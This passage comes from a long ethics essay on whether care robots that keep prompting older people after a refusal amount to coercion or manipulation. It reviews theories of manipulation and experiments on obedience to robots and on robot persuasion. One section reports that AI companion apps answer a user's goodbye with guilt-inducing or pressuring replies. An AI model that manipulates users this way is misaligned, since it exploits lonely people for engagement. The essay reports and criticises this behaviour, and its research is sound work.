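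Klenk's theory handles this better than the others. Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. The developer chose a method that gets Marie to walk and never asked whether it showed her any reason to, so the developer is negligent in this sense even without wishing to harass her. But the theory is very broad. Nurses don't usually smile to reveal reasons either, and Cohen points out that people don't normally call smiling at a clerk manipulative. Klenk's test is still a good question for designers to ask.

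Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work and treats it as a cluster concept, which has typical features but no fixed set that every case must share. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cluster. Its features include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

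The robot with the fixed schedule has unwanted effects on Marie but few of the other features, because it asks everyone the same thing in the same way. The robot that adapts to her has more of them. It may have learned the hours when she is most likely to give in, she cannot see how it chooses when to ask, and she probably didn't expect it to experiment on her. It is therefore the more manipulative of the two, even if it asks less often. Cohen's approach can rank designs in this way, but a manufacturer cannot use it to determine exactly when a robot becomes manipulative, because it sets no sharp boundary.

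### When the person depends on the robot

The same prompt can be trivial for one person and hard for another to refuse. Jacobs observes that a device is tireless and may reach people in bedrooms and bathrooms, where they would not let in a human persuader. To explain who is most exposed to this pressure, Jacobs uses a classification of vulnerability by Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds. Some vulnerability is inherent in having a body and needing other people, and some comes from a person's situation. Situational vulnerability is "pathogenic" when a measure intended to reduce someone's vulnerability has made it worse or created a new one.

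Jacobs illustrates this with Miriam, a fictional 88-year-old who lives at home and has trouble remembering her medicines. She uses a GlowCap, a pill-bottle cap that lights up when a dose is due and can send reports to her family and carers. Because Miriam relies on these people, she may be reluctant to refuse to share the reports, and she may realise that they could use the reports to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. The light itself exerts hardly any pressure, but it is hard to ignore because Miriam depends on the people who see the reports.

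Loneliness could also add to the pressure. Faden and colleagues' patient gave in to stay on good terms with his doctor, and a lonely person might give in to stay on good terms with a robot, especially if nothing else speaks to her on most days. A displeased face on a screen would then distress her more than it would someone who has visitors. She might also be too fond of the robot to silence it, in which case the off switch that protects most users would do little to protect her.

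Practical reliance has a similar effect. Jacobs argues that dependent people often can't just stop using a persuasive device they no longer want. For someone recovering from severe burnout, for example, the device may be part of the plan for getting back to work, and giving it up could complicate the return.

Lonely users are a problem for Kligman and Culver's second threshold, which depends on what we could expect of *any* rational person. Most rational people could ignore a robot's invitations all day, so by that standard the robot does not coerce a lonely woman who finds it almost impossible to refuse. Joel Rudinow's definition, by contrast, counts pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness. That covers a robot tuned to someone's loneliness but not one whose ordinary schedule happens to put the most pressure on lonely people. This exclusion is hard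 to justify for care robots, because their makers know that many users will be ill, isolated or both.

Dependence doesn't always make prompts worse. A lonely person might look forward to being asked, and Jacobs warns that labelling whole groups as vulnerable can lead to stereotyping and unjustified paternalism. Jacobs's cases are invented, so they show how dependence could increase pressure, but not how often or by how much. A robot's makers would have to learn that from the people who live with it.

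### Was "coercion" the right word?

Most of what Marie's robot does is better described as "manipulative pressure" than as coercion. Its prompts could be coercive if they do real harm or if the person depends heavily on the robot. Draper and Sorell could defend their sentence using their own wider definition of coercion, but most readers will take the word in its stronger sense.

The label affects how much the robot's defenders have to justify. Jacobs regards manipulating people as always impermissible, and coercing them as permissible only if they are a danger to themselves or others. Most philosophers are more lenient about manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that the presumption against manipulation can be cancelled by circumstances or outweighed by other considerations. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much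 of it smooths ordinary social life. A critic who gives up the word "coercion" therefore has to show what is wrong with this pressure on this person. A defender can reply that a few weeks of nagging might protect Marie's choices later.

Whether we call the prompts coercion matters much less for consent, because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent too. If Marie says "Oh, all right" to a new walking plan after a week of prompts, the nurse should not treat that as agreement. Cohen does think that you validly consent when you sell your shoes to the rich man, but the rich man leaves you no worse off if you refuse, whereas the robot keeps asking.

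Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics often has less need to define manipulation than to identify the feature people are complaining about and ask whether it is objectionable. In Marie's case, refusing only brings another prompt, and a designer can change that without settling what to call it. The argument about persistence doesn't need the word "manipulation" either, but it does need an account of how much autonomy people lose by giving in. Someone who grudgingly walks to the window once may lose very little, while someone who has stopped refusing anything may lose a great deal.

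## Experiments on robots that press people to comply

The second step of the argument is that enough repetition makes some people comply without being convinced. To test this, researchers need people who have said no, a robot that asks again, and a way to find out whether those who give in have changed their minds. Experiments on obedience to robots come closest to such a test, although they measured what people did far more carefully than what people thought.

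### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, tested whether people would continue a very dull task because a robot told them to. They adapted the method from Stanley Milgram's studies of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. At the University of Manitoba, participants only had to change file name endings from .jpg to .png, supposedly to provide data for machine learning. Two of the researchers explain in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

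Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The others had Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot with a childlike voice. The researchers said Nao had advanced artificial intelligence, but a person in the next room was controlling it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

When someone tried to quit, the experimenter had four prods to use in order. The first was "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the experimenter said that there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to go on, and finally, "The experiment requires that you continue." The experimenter restarted with the first prod the next time the person tried to leave. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant objected five times.

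In the experiment, 46% of participants obeyed the robot to the end, compared with 86% for the human, although the researchers had expected people to ignore the robot. Participants argued with it, offered it compromises and tried to reason with it. Many pointed out that they were free to leave, and then carried on. Some did as the robot asked but said afterwards that it might have been broken, so they probably complied without being persuaded by its reasons.

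The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition. The prods became more insistent each time, and the first one gave a reason, so a participant might have stayed because the laboratory seemed to need the data. There was also no comparison group that heard only one prod, so we can't tell how many participants would have stayed after a single request.

Participants may have been obeying whoever built the robot and put it in charge. Cormier and colleagues, in a passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, suggest that people may transfer the authority from the robot to a person. Marie might similarly walk to the window because she thinks the nurse wants her to. In that case, the nurse's authority would matter more than the robot's tireless prompting.

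The actor used the same prods as the robot and got nearly twice as many people to finish. The 80-minute sessions were too short for either to need rest, so the experiment did not test a robot's one advantage over a nurse, which is that it can keep prompting people for weeks.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of follow-up experiments that compared a human with several kinds of robot. About half of the participants continued a tedious task under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the shape of the robot's body nor whether people thought it was acting on its own made a detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the robot's apparent authority mattered more.

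### What other laboratories found

A separate American team got similar results with a different task. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) asked people to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images and to practise until they felt ready for a test, which did not exist. The first four times a participant asked to move on to the test, a coach urged them to keep practising, and the fourth time the coach called this "absolutely essential". The practice ended when the participant asked a fifth time.

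The coach was a human, a Nao robot or a Roomba (a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner) in a specially printed shell. In the second experiment only, the coach could also be Baxter, a robot about six feet tall. The figures show how long people went on after first asking to stop.

| Coach | 60 people from a university campus | 91 air force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
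| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | not used | 7.8 minutes |

Four prompts from a robot therefore kept people going for about ten more minutes, or two and a half minutes per prompt. Neither a large body nor a human shape increased compliance, and the cadets, who are trained to follow orders, obeyed the robots about as much as the civilians did. In the first experiment, people continued for about 16 minutes with a coach in the room and 12 with one on a video link, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

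These averages may be slightly too low. Haring and colleagues excluded seven people from the first experiment for not finishing within the hour, and some of them may have found it hardest to insist on stopping.

It is hard to say whether the coaches convinced anyone. In one prompt, the coach told participants that they could improve their performance, which is a reason to practise if they believed it. But the researchers showed them made-up scores on their screens that were just above the pass mark. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback was not much help. Participants kept searching the images as accurately for a robot as for a human, so they were not just waiting for the session to end, but conscientious people often work carefully at tasks they think are pointless.

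Both teams found that people obeyed a human more than a robot, but Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) found no such difference in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. In a milder version of Milgram's procedure, either a professor or a robot told participants to give electric shocks to someone in the next room, and obedience was very high in both cases. With only 20 people in each group, nearly all of them obedient, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that the difference in obedience to humans and robots depends on the situation.

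### Authority can make a robot less persuasive

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that authority made a robot less persuasive, the opposite of what Geiskkovitch and colleagues thought. Their robot, Pepper, helped people with difficult memory and attention tasks. After a person answered, Pepper suggested a different answer, and the person could then change theirs.

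For some of the participants, Pepper ran the experiment alone. For the rest, Saunderson ran it and presented Pepper as a helper. People moved further towards Pepper's suggestions when it was a helper than when it was in charge. They also followed it more when it offered money for right answers than when it deducted money for wrong ones. (The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes the rewards as coming first, so practice or tiredness might explain part of that second difference.)

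The study had only 32 participants, aged 18 to 41 according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* Men seemed to resist the robot in charge more strongly. Saunderson and Nejat offer several possible explanations, including that people did not accept a robot as a legitimate authority or felt it threatened their autonomy.

The two findings may be compatible, because the robots had different tasks. Pepper had to change what people thought was the right answer, while the Manitoba robot only had to keep them at a desk. A robot in charge may get people to comply while making them less inclined to believe it. If so, giving Marie's robot a sterner manner might get her to walk more but make her less likely to believe what it tells her. No experiment described here has compared compliance and belief in the same people, so this is only a guess.

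Saunderson had care homes in mind. In *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, he tells Hopkin about residents who refuse a meal or a pill, and carers who sit with them for ten to twenty minutes explaining why it matters. The French carer in the focus groups defended this kind of human persistence, but in the experiment Pepper made only one suggestion and accepted the answer.

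### Asking someone to walk to please the robot

A robot can also put pressure on people by appealing to its own supposed feelings. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a request much like the one Marie gets. The 135 participants, aged about 25 on average, sat on a sofa and played a guessing game for ten minutes with Misty, a desktop robot with big eyes and a child's voice. Misty then said it needed five minutes to prepare a questionnaire and asked them to stand up and walk around in the meantime.

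Half the participants heard a health reason, such as research showing that active breaks improve physical health. For the other half, the robot looked slightly concerned and made a relational appeal, such as "It would make me happy if you could stand up and walk around". The researchers had told everyone that the experiment was about their bodies' responses during a game, so that they would not guess their walk was being timed.

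| | Relational appeal (68 people) | Health reason (67 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time active, out of 307 seconds | 207 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Active for the whole break | 25 people | 12 people |
| Never stood up | 4 people | 7 people |
| Felt threat to freedom, from 1 to 7 | 2.56 | 2.43 |

The relational appeal kept people standing 43 seconds longer, a statistically significant difference. It did not significantly change how many stood up, since nearly everyone did. People felt little threat to their freedom from either appeal and rated both as socially appropriate.

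Halfway through the study, with 66 participants, the researchers found no significant difference between the appeals. They then recruited more people and used a stricter significance threshold to correct for analyzing the data twice. The effect is therefore probably not a result of when they chose to stop collecting data, but it is modest and comes from one laboratory.

An earlier video study by members of the same group had suggested the opposite. Viewers were less inclined to change their habits when a robot said things like "I will like you more if you can be more physically active" than when it gave health reasons. They also found the relational appeals less appropriate and reacted against them more strongly. Xu and colleagues suggest that viewers noticed the pressure because they saw both kinds of appeal and could compare them. The viewers had also only imagined sitting for a long time,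 and had not played a game with the robot beforehand. The video study measured intentions, while the later experiment timed what people did. Someone might sincerely reject an appeal when asked about it, yet still find it awkward to stay seated in front of a worried-looking robot.

The relational appeal seems to get people to comply without convincing them that walking is good for them. The reason it gives, that the robot would be happy, is false if the robot has no feelings, and so fails Spahn's requirement that a persuasive message be true. The appeal also took only one request, so limiting how often a robot may ask does not rule out this kind of influence.

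### Forces that work against persistence

Draper and Sorell worried that persistence might succeed. It could also fail, either because people start to resist or because they stop paying attention.

Reactance is the urge to resist that people feel when they think their freedom is threatened. They may get angry, or adopt the opposite of the view someone is pressing on them. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) measured reactance in an online study of 335 adults with an average age of 42. Participants watched videos in which they and a delivery robot reached a small lift at the same time, and then chose who would go first. If they gave way, they had to wait 30 seconds. The robot either asked, "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered, "Let me go first!", and in both cases explained that the food would get cold.

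The order provoked more reactance than the polite request, and people trusted and accepted the robot less. Yet they were about equally willing to let it go first. So annoyance does not always change what people do, and a company that counted only successful deliveries would miss these negative reactions.

Participants' expectations also affected how they reacted. Before the encounter, Babel and colleagues told some participants that the robot would behave submissively and give priority to humans. This group showed more reactance when the robot asked politely than in an earlier trial when it said nothing, even though the robot then waited. Participants led to expect an assertive robot, which then went first, showed less reactance when it asked politely than when it was silent. Older people who think of a care robot as a servant, as some in the focus groups did, might therefore resent even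 a courteous prompt. But the request in the lift was for the benefit of the robot or its customer, while Marie's robot is asking her to do something for her own leg.

In their 2026 review of health robots, Xu and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot encouraged people to exercise with remarks such as "Can you even make it?" The experiment suggests that such harshness can motivate people. Xu and colleagues think researchers could explore negative strategies further, but warn that repeating them might leave users feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised.

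The experiment with Misty provides some evidence of habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus as it becomes familiar. The first 66 participants came back a week later, played much the same game and heard a similar request to walk around. Their active time fell by about 59 seconds, more than the difference between the two appeals, and the number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18.

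Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off, and that participants may have realised the robot did not respond to what they did. People may also be less polite to a robot they already know. The researchers cite a study in which a conversational agent kept repeating the same advice, and its users became less motivated and eventually bored and annoyed.

In this experiment, the second request worked less well than the first, the opposite of what we would expect if repetition wore people down. But most participants had agreed the first time, and the requests were a full week apart. A robot that asks again half an hour after a refusal might have a different effect, because the person has had little time to forget the last prompt or recover from it.

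Habituation and reactance would affect Marie differently. If she has grown used to the robot's invitations, they no longer work, but they don't bother her much either. If they provoke reactance, each one bothers her more, and she may refuse more stubbornly. A persistent robot can therefore harm people even if they never give in. Marie's refusal would protect her autonomy, but she would be less at peace, and her leg might suffer if she rejected a walk that she would otherwise have taken by herself.

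### Asking for something else after a refusal

Persistence usually means repeating the same request, but people often change what they ask for. Psychologists have studied two ways of doing this. With the foot-in-the-door technique, someone asks for a small favour and, once the other person has agreed, asks for a bigger one. With the door-in-the-face technique, someone starts with a request so large that the other person is almost certain to refuse, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along.

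Marie's robot could use either. It might ask her to stand up for a moment and, once she was standing, suggest walking to the window. Or it might propose a walk round the garden, wait for her to refuse, and then suggest going only as far as the window.

The usual explanation of the first technique is that people like to be consistent with what they have already agreed to. The second seems to work because the smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. Neither technique has to give the person a new reason to think the walk is worthwhile, so either could get them to comply without convincing them.

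Door-in-the-face is more relevant because it starts with a refusal. But if it worked for a robot, that would not show that repeating a request works, because the second request must be smaller to look like a concession. Offering a shorter walk can also be a sincere response to someone who has said that the long one is too much. Whether the robot is accommodating Marie or manipulating her depends partly on whether it ever expected her to take the long walk round the garden.

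Three of the 39 health-robot studies reviewed by Xu and colleagues relied on reciprocity, one of the ideas behind these techniques. In one, a workplace robot asked people for a small voluntary favour, such as returning books, and then offered them exercise instructions as a favour in return. Strategies based on commitment, which would include foot-in-the-door, seem to be largely unexplored in this field, according to the review.

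### Apps that ignore a goodbye

Software can press people without having a body. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps, which let users chat with an artificial friend or partner, respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds.

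Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user to answer questions. In others, the companion carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

This last tactic is the closest to the afternoon prompts that Marie ignored. The companion keeps talking as if the user hadn't said goodbye, without arguing or making it obviously unpleasant to leave. The user then has to say goodbye again or leave while it is still talking. Many people find that difficult with a human, and a lonely user might find it difficult with a companion.

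The replies show that products already on sale pressure people who have announced a decision, but not how people respond, because a language model played the user. Closing an app is also easier than getting away from a robot in the living room. And the apps press users to keep talking to them, which presumably benefits the apps' makers, whereas a care robot's prompts are at least meant to benefit the user.

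### How rarely researchers measure pressure

Most research on health robots measures whether people did what the robot wanted. In the 39 studies covered by the 2026 review by Xu and colleagues, researchers measured success by watching or filming people, using sensors, taking measurements such as heart rate, or asking people about their behaviour and motivation. The review catalogued only outcomes connected with behaviour change, so it gives no count of studies that measured felt pressure or autonomy. The experiment with Misty, which appears to be among the 39, did measure people's sense of a threat to their freedom. The reviewers urged other researchers to look for harmful effects such as reactance as well as compliance.

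The review also classifies what the robots did into 24 strategies, from demonstrating exercises to making eye contact. Asking again after a refusal is not one of them. Robots that made suggestions may well have repeated some of them, but evidently nobody treated repetition as a separate strategy.

Short studies could hardly have detected people being worn down slowly. Fourteen of the 18 laboratory studies involved a single session, as did 11 of the 20 field studies. Nine of the 39 studies concerned older adults, and according to the review, only one of these took place in private homes, over seven daily sessions.

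The experiments on obedience and persuasion described above share the same limits. Most participants were in their late teens or twenties. They renamed files, searched radar images or played a game, and they knew they would go home that day. A dull task takes up some of a student's time, but walking is painful for Marie and she fears a fall. She might therefore hold out much longer than the students did, although she can't go home to get away from the robot.

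### How to test for wearing down

None of these experiments varied how many prompts people received after refusing, and neither did the field study that placed prompting robots in older people's homes in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Counting how many people eventually comply would not be enough. For example, a robot might ask each of 100 people who have refused a walk up to five more times, stopping if the person goes.

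| What happens over time | Chance that a person still refusing will go at each prompt | People who have gone after five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt is a fresh chance | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 41 |
| Prompts wear people down | 2%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% | 42 |
| People get used to the prompts | 18%, 14%, 10%, 6%, 2% | 42 |

The totals are almost identical, but only the second row describes what Draper and Sorell feared. In the first row, more prompts produce more walks only because people have more chances to feel like going. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record the response to each prompt. Even then the pattern could mislead them, because the people who are easiest to persuade will go first. Later prompts then reach mostly stubborn people, which can hide a gradual weakening of each person's resistance.

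A better trial would randomly assign people to hear zero, one or five further prompts after refusing a walk. The group with no further prompts is essential because some people will go for a walk later anyway. Someone unconnected with the robot would then ask participants privately whether they now thought the walk was worth taking. If five prompts produced many more walks than one, but no more people who thought the walk was worth taking, the second step would have good support. Running the trial for several weeks would show whether people gave in more often, stopped listening or unplugged the robot.

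Such a trial would have to put older people under the pressure being studied. Researchers normally protect participants by telling them they can stop at any time. The Manitoba participants knew this and many stayed anyway, so older people at home would need a stronger safeguard, such as a person outside the research team who checks on them regularly and can switch the prompts off.

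## Autonomy over time: pressing now to protect choice later

A defender of persistent robots can accept that pressure reduces Marie's autonomy this afternoon but argue that it may protect her autonomy next year. If she stays in her chair, her legs will weaken and she may eventually be unable to reach the kitchen or the front door. She might then have to move to a place where other people decide when she eats and goes to bed. Compared with that, a few weeks of unwelcome prompts could be a small loss. This defence is stronger than ordinary paternalism because it counts Marie's later choices as well as her present ones, rather than ranking her health above her choices.

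Pressing Marie to walk now can protect her choices later only if the walks keep her mobile, she is unwilling to take them without pressure, and the pressure does not put her off walking altogether. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people like Marie would lose the ability to walk unaided within a year, and that a persistent robot would reduce this to 20. Ten people would keep an ability that matters a great deal to them. The other 90 would put up with a year of pressure that made no difference to whether they could walk, and nobody could tell in advance which group Marie was in.

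Also, Marie stands to lose her independence before her autonomy. The defence therefore works best where losing an ability would lead to other people making the person's decisions, as a move to a care home might.

### Why Sorell and Draper rank autonomy first

Sorell and Draper give autonomy priority mainly because they apply the norms of able-bodied adult life to old age, as in the comparison with a middle-aged woman who neglects her physiotherapy. They think these norms still apply when someone is frail or dependent, just as a middle-aged man whose daughter cooks and does his laundry can still choose friends she dislikes.

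They also worry that exceptions would be hard to limit. Almost everything becomes riskier with age, so if any risk of harm were enough to override an older person's decisions, she would have few left to make. They would therefore let users turn off a robot's prompts to use a walking frame, and perhaps turn them on again later.

These reasons count against overriding Marie's choices for the sake of her safety, but they are less decisive against limiting some of her choices now so that she has more later. Sorell and Draper think a robot should refuse to drop its user over a balcony, partly because death ends the exercise of autonomy. A defender of persistent prompting could say that losing the ability to walk also ends many choices. But death ends all choices at once, while Marie's legs weaken slowly, so she has time to change her mind without being pressed.

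Sorell and Draper also ask whether people who depend heavily on carers should have less freedom to take risks, since the carers have to deal with the results. They leave the burden of proof with the carers. However, they were writing about moderately frail people with little cognitive impairment, and they say the hardest trade-offs don't arise for that group.

### Preferring an obedient robot

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, returned to what the ACCOMPANY focus groups had said about Marie to find out how far a robot could act as a "re-enablement coach", encouraging people to do what they still can instead of doing it for them. The researchers describe a "care gap" between the abilities a person has and those she needs to live at home. A robot that does too much may become a "wedge" that widens this gap.

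Participants nevertheless tended to want the robot to obey. One older person in Birmingham said any adult has the right to refuse, "And not to put up with being nagged at". This objection is more about persistence itself than the complaint about "Big Brother" from another Birmingham group. But an older person in Hertfordshire, who had spent four months sitting in a chair, thought the robot should tell Marie to move more often, because "You need a lot of persuasion to get up from that chair", especially when you know it will hurt. People who have been in Marie's position may know better than others how welcome that persuasion can be.

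It is unclear how much the older participants had considered the abilities they might lose over time with an obedient robot. Bedaf and colleagues write that every group discussed the tension between respecting autonomy and preserving independence, but their list of topics records independence as a topic only among informal and professional carers. If the list is right, the older people chose obedience without much discussion of this loss, and some might have chosen differently if a facilitator had raised it.

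Some professional carers doubted that pressure would protect those abilities. In a Dutch group, one preferred an agreement to watch television until six and then walk for five minutes, rather than having a robot simply switch the television off at six. Another thought that switching it off would only increase resentment of exercise. If that happens, pressing Marie today means that she walks less next year, so the pressure can't be defended as a way to protect her choices later.

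### Keeping someone to her own resolution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of manipulation discusses a case in which manipulation could reduce someone's autonomy in the moment but increase it overall. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The friend interferes with her judgement, but she ends up doing what she had decided for herself, and she will probably have more control over her life without the partner.

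The case is persuasive largely because the resolution is her own. As far as we know, Marie has made no such resolution, and the nurse wants her to walk. Louis, the poker player, fits better because he is determined to keep living in his own home. If he had decided to exercise his weak leg for that reason, a robot that pressed him on a lazy morning would be helping him carry out his own decision. For Marie, a defender can only appeal to a wish she presumably has, such as staying out of a care home. That is weaker support, since she might prefer to pursue that aim another way or accept the risk.

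Autonomy overall also depends on the long-term effects of the pressure. The friend may need to intervene only once, but a robot might press Marie every day for years, and she could gradually learn that refusing is pointless. She would then have stronger legs but be less used to deciding things for herself. A robot that presses someone for six weeks after a fracture and then stops is much easier to defend than one with no end date.

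### Agreements made before the robot arrives

If Marie had asked for the pressure in advance, the robot would be holding her to her own resolution. Some focus group participants assumed that she had at least agreed to have the robot and so ought to cooperate with it. An older French participant compared this to visiting a doctor, which is pointless if you don't take the medicine. Several informal carers thought that if someone ignored the robot, its provider could give it to somebody else.

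However, the comparison with the doctor doesn't justify persistence. A patient who doesn't take her tablets may have wasted the doctor's time, but the doctor doesn't visit several times a day to ask about them. If Marie breaks her side of an agreement, the provider may have a reason to take the robot back, but it does not follow that the robot may keep pressing her.

Draper and Sorell propose a procedure based on the participants' assumption. The authority that offers the robot first explains what it can do, asks the person which functions would be useful, and tells her how she can refuse or stop cooperating. They recommend doing this individually and face to face. She then has a trial period with the robot, and perhaps a period without it for comparison. She can normally also veto the sharing of her data with particular people.

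After the trial, repeated non-adherence can reach a threshold that triggers an interview about removing the robot. At the interview she can see the evidence and discuss it. She might decide to cooperate more, or the discussion might reveal a fault in the agreement. It might also lead her to reconsider whether living independently still suits her. A great advantage of this procedure is that a human takes over after enough refusals, so the robot never has to persuade her.

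The person should be able to stop the robot's prompts during the trial, because she may need that option most in the first weeks. Draper and Sorell suggest that the options to refuse or withdraw might begin only after the trial, so that she finds out what living with the robot is like. She could still find that out with a way to stop the prompts.

The right to stop cooperating also conflicts with the threshold. If each refusal counts as non-adherence, using that right brings Marie closer to an interview at which she could lose the robot and begin to doubt that she can stay at home. That prospect could put far more pressure on her than another invitation to the window. To avoid this, the provider would have to count only the times she doesn't do something she still agrees to do. It would also need her permission to look at the robot's record, because Draper and Sorell don't think health professionals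 should use it to check a patient's account without consent.

A more basic objection is that consent means little when the alternative is a care home. One British participant, an informal carer, wanted users to sign that they were accepting the robot "instead of going into a care home". But another, an older person who expected Marie to cooperate, assumed that nobody had given her that ultimatum.

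Consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad. Surgeons rightly accept consent from patients who agree because they would otherwise die. It matters more why the alternative is bad. If nobody can offer Marie any other help, her agreement is reluctant but real. But if the council could send a home help and refuses in order to make her take the robot, it has narrowed her options itself, much as the employer in Zimmerman's example stopped the islander from leaving.

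Her signature shows that she prefers a robot to a care home, but it is very weak evidence that she accepts eight prompts a day. The provider should ask her about the prompts separately and let her refuse them without losing the robot.

### Binding a later self

Suppose Marie freely agrees in January to eight prompts a day, but in March she wants them to stop. Philosophers often discuss such cases through the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Jon Elster made this a model of rational self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In what psychiatrists call "Ulysses contracts", patients who expect a relapse agree in advance to treatment they will probably refuse when ill.

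The crew had good reason to ignore Ulysses. He knew that the song would disturb his judgement and roughly when this would end, and he had given instructions for that situation. Marie, however, may be just as clear-headed in March as she was in January, and better informed. In January she had to guess what the prompts would be like, but after seven weeks at eight a day she has heard nearly 400, and may have found that walking hurts more than she expected.

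Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harder case. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates intends to give the land to the peasants, but fears losing his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she might feel bound to the young man she promised, and think that the older one cannot release her. But her promise was for the benefit of the peasants, who would lose their land if she broke it. Marie's agreement is for her own benefit, so holding her to it after she has reconsidered is much harder to justify.

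While Marie has the capacity to decide, a prior agreement can justify the robot in raising the subject again, and can mean that she has accepted a certain number of prompts. But it cannot override a considered refusal, and it ends if she says she no longer wants it. The robot could respect both the agreement and her refusal by asking, "In January you wanted me to keep on at you about this. Do you still want that?"

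Dementia makes it less clear which wishes should count. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person had while competent should guide her care, even if she now seems to want something else, because those earlier wishes express her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser objected that carers should attend to the person in front of them, whose interests may have changed. Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them, arguing that many people with dementia can still value things even when they can no longer work out how to pursue them.

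### What people want from an agent as memory declines

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) found something closer to the reverse of the usual picture of self-binding, which has a determined earlier self and a later self who resists. They showed storyboards about AI agents to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and to nine pairs of a person with memory problems and the relative who looked after them. In one story, an agent brought up a woman's recent driving mistakes in front of her son. In another, it locked the front door when a man who tended to wander off tried to leave.

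The healthy participants wanted an agent that worked in the background under their control. As one put it, an agent "can only do what you tell 'em". Those with memory problems wanted it to play an active part and speak for them when they became less able to speak for themselves. One 70-year-old woman thought the agent should be part of her legal papers, like a will, and that she would have to arrange this while she still had her faculties. The relatives mostly wanted to keep the final say.

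If people's wishes change in this way, a strict agreement made in good health could deny them help that they later want. People should therefore be able to revise such agreements in both directions. But Chang and colleagues compared different people rather than following the same people over time. The groups also overlapped, since seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems in the questionnaire. People in the other group answered alongside the relatives who cared for them, which may have affected their answers. Someone can also want a machine to advocate for her, for example by reporting her wishes to a lawyer, without wanting it to press her. A machine that repeats a nurse's request may not be acting on her behalf.

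The study also suggests that the people best able to make a prior agreement may be the least willing to discuss one. Many healthy participants worried that adopting such an agent would make them more likely to develop dementia. One said, after seeing a story about unpaid bills, "You could forget sometimes, but I don't forget". Yet they expected an agent to know them intimately if they ever needed it, which it would be unlikely to do unless they had adopted it earlier.

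### Responding to a "no" in dementia

People with dementia often refuse meals, showers and medicines as well as new devices. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, gives several possible reasons. The person may not have understood the question, or may find "no" the easiest answer. She may also be reacting to baby talk, an invasion of her privacy or a carer who pushes too hard. In the last case, a robot that pressed harder after she refused would add to the pressure that made her refuse.

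By default, Nordgren would accept the person's refusal. If a meal, wash or medicine cannot wait, carers and close family may agree to influence the person, and Nordgren lists eight ways to do so, from mild methods to coercion. The last column shows which of them Nordgren would consider using to get someone to accept a robot, provided it is in the person's best interest.

| Method | Example from ordinary care | To get someone to accept a robot |
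|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explaining at the person's own level | Yes |
| Rephrasing the question | "This is just a test, don't you want to try?" | Yes |
| Rational persuasion | Giving reasons why eating matters | Yes |
| Nudging | "It's a lovely day out. Let's go out" | Yes |
| Incentive | Ice cream after a shower | Perhaps |
| Appeal to authority | "This is doctor's orders" | Perhaps |
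| Deception | Hiding crumbled pills in food | No |
| Coercion | Taking someone to hospital against their will after a fall | Probably not |

Nordgren accepts less pressure on people to use technology than to eat or take medicine, because technology is usually a useful extra. Nordgren is especially wary of pressing people to use devices they have to pay for. Deceiving or forcing someone into having a robot is hard to justify when more help from human carers would be better.

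Nordgren asks how a carer may get someone to accept a robot, which is a slightly different question from the one about persistence. Marie's robot is trying to get her to accept a tablet or a walk. The antibiotic is necessary, while the robot may be an optional extra, so Nordgren's reasoning might allow more pressure about the tablet than about the robot. It doesn't follow that the robot should apply that pressure, because Nordgren relies on carers and family to judge each case.

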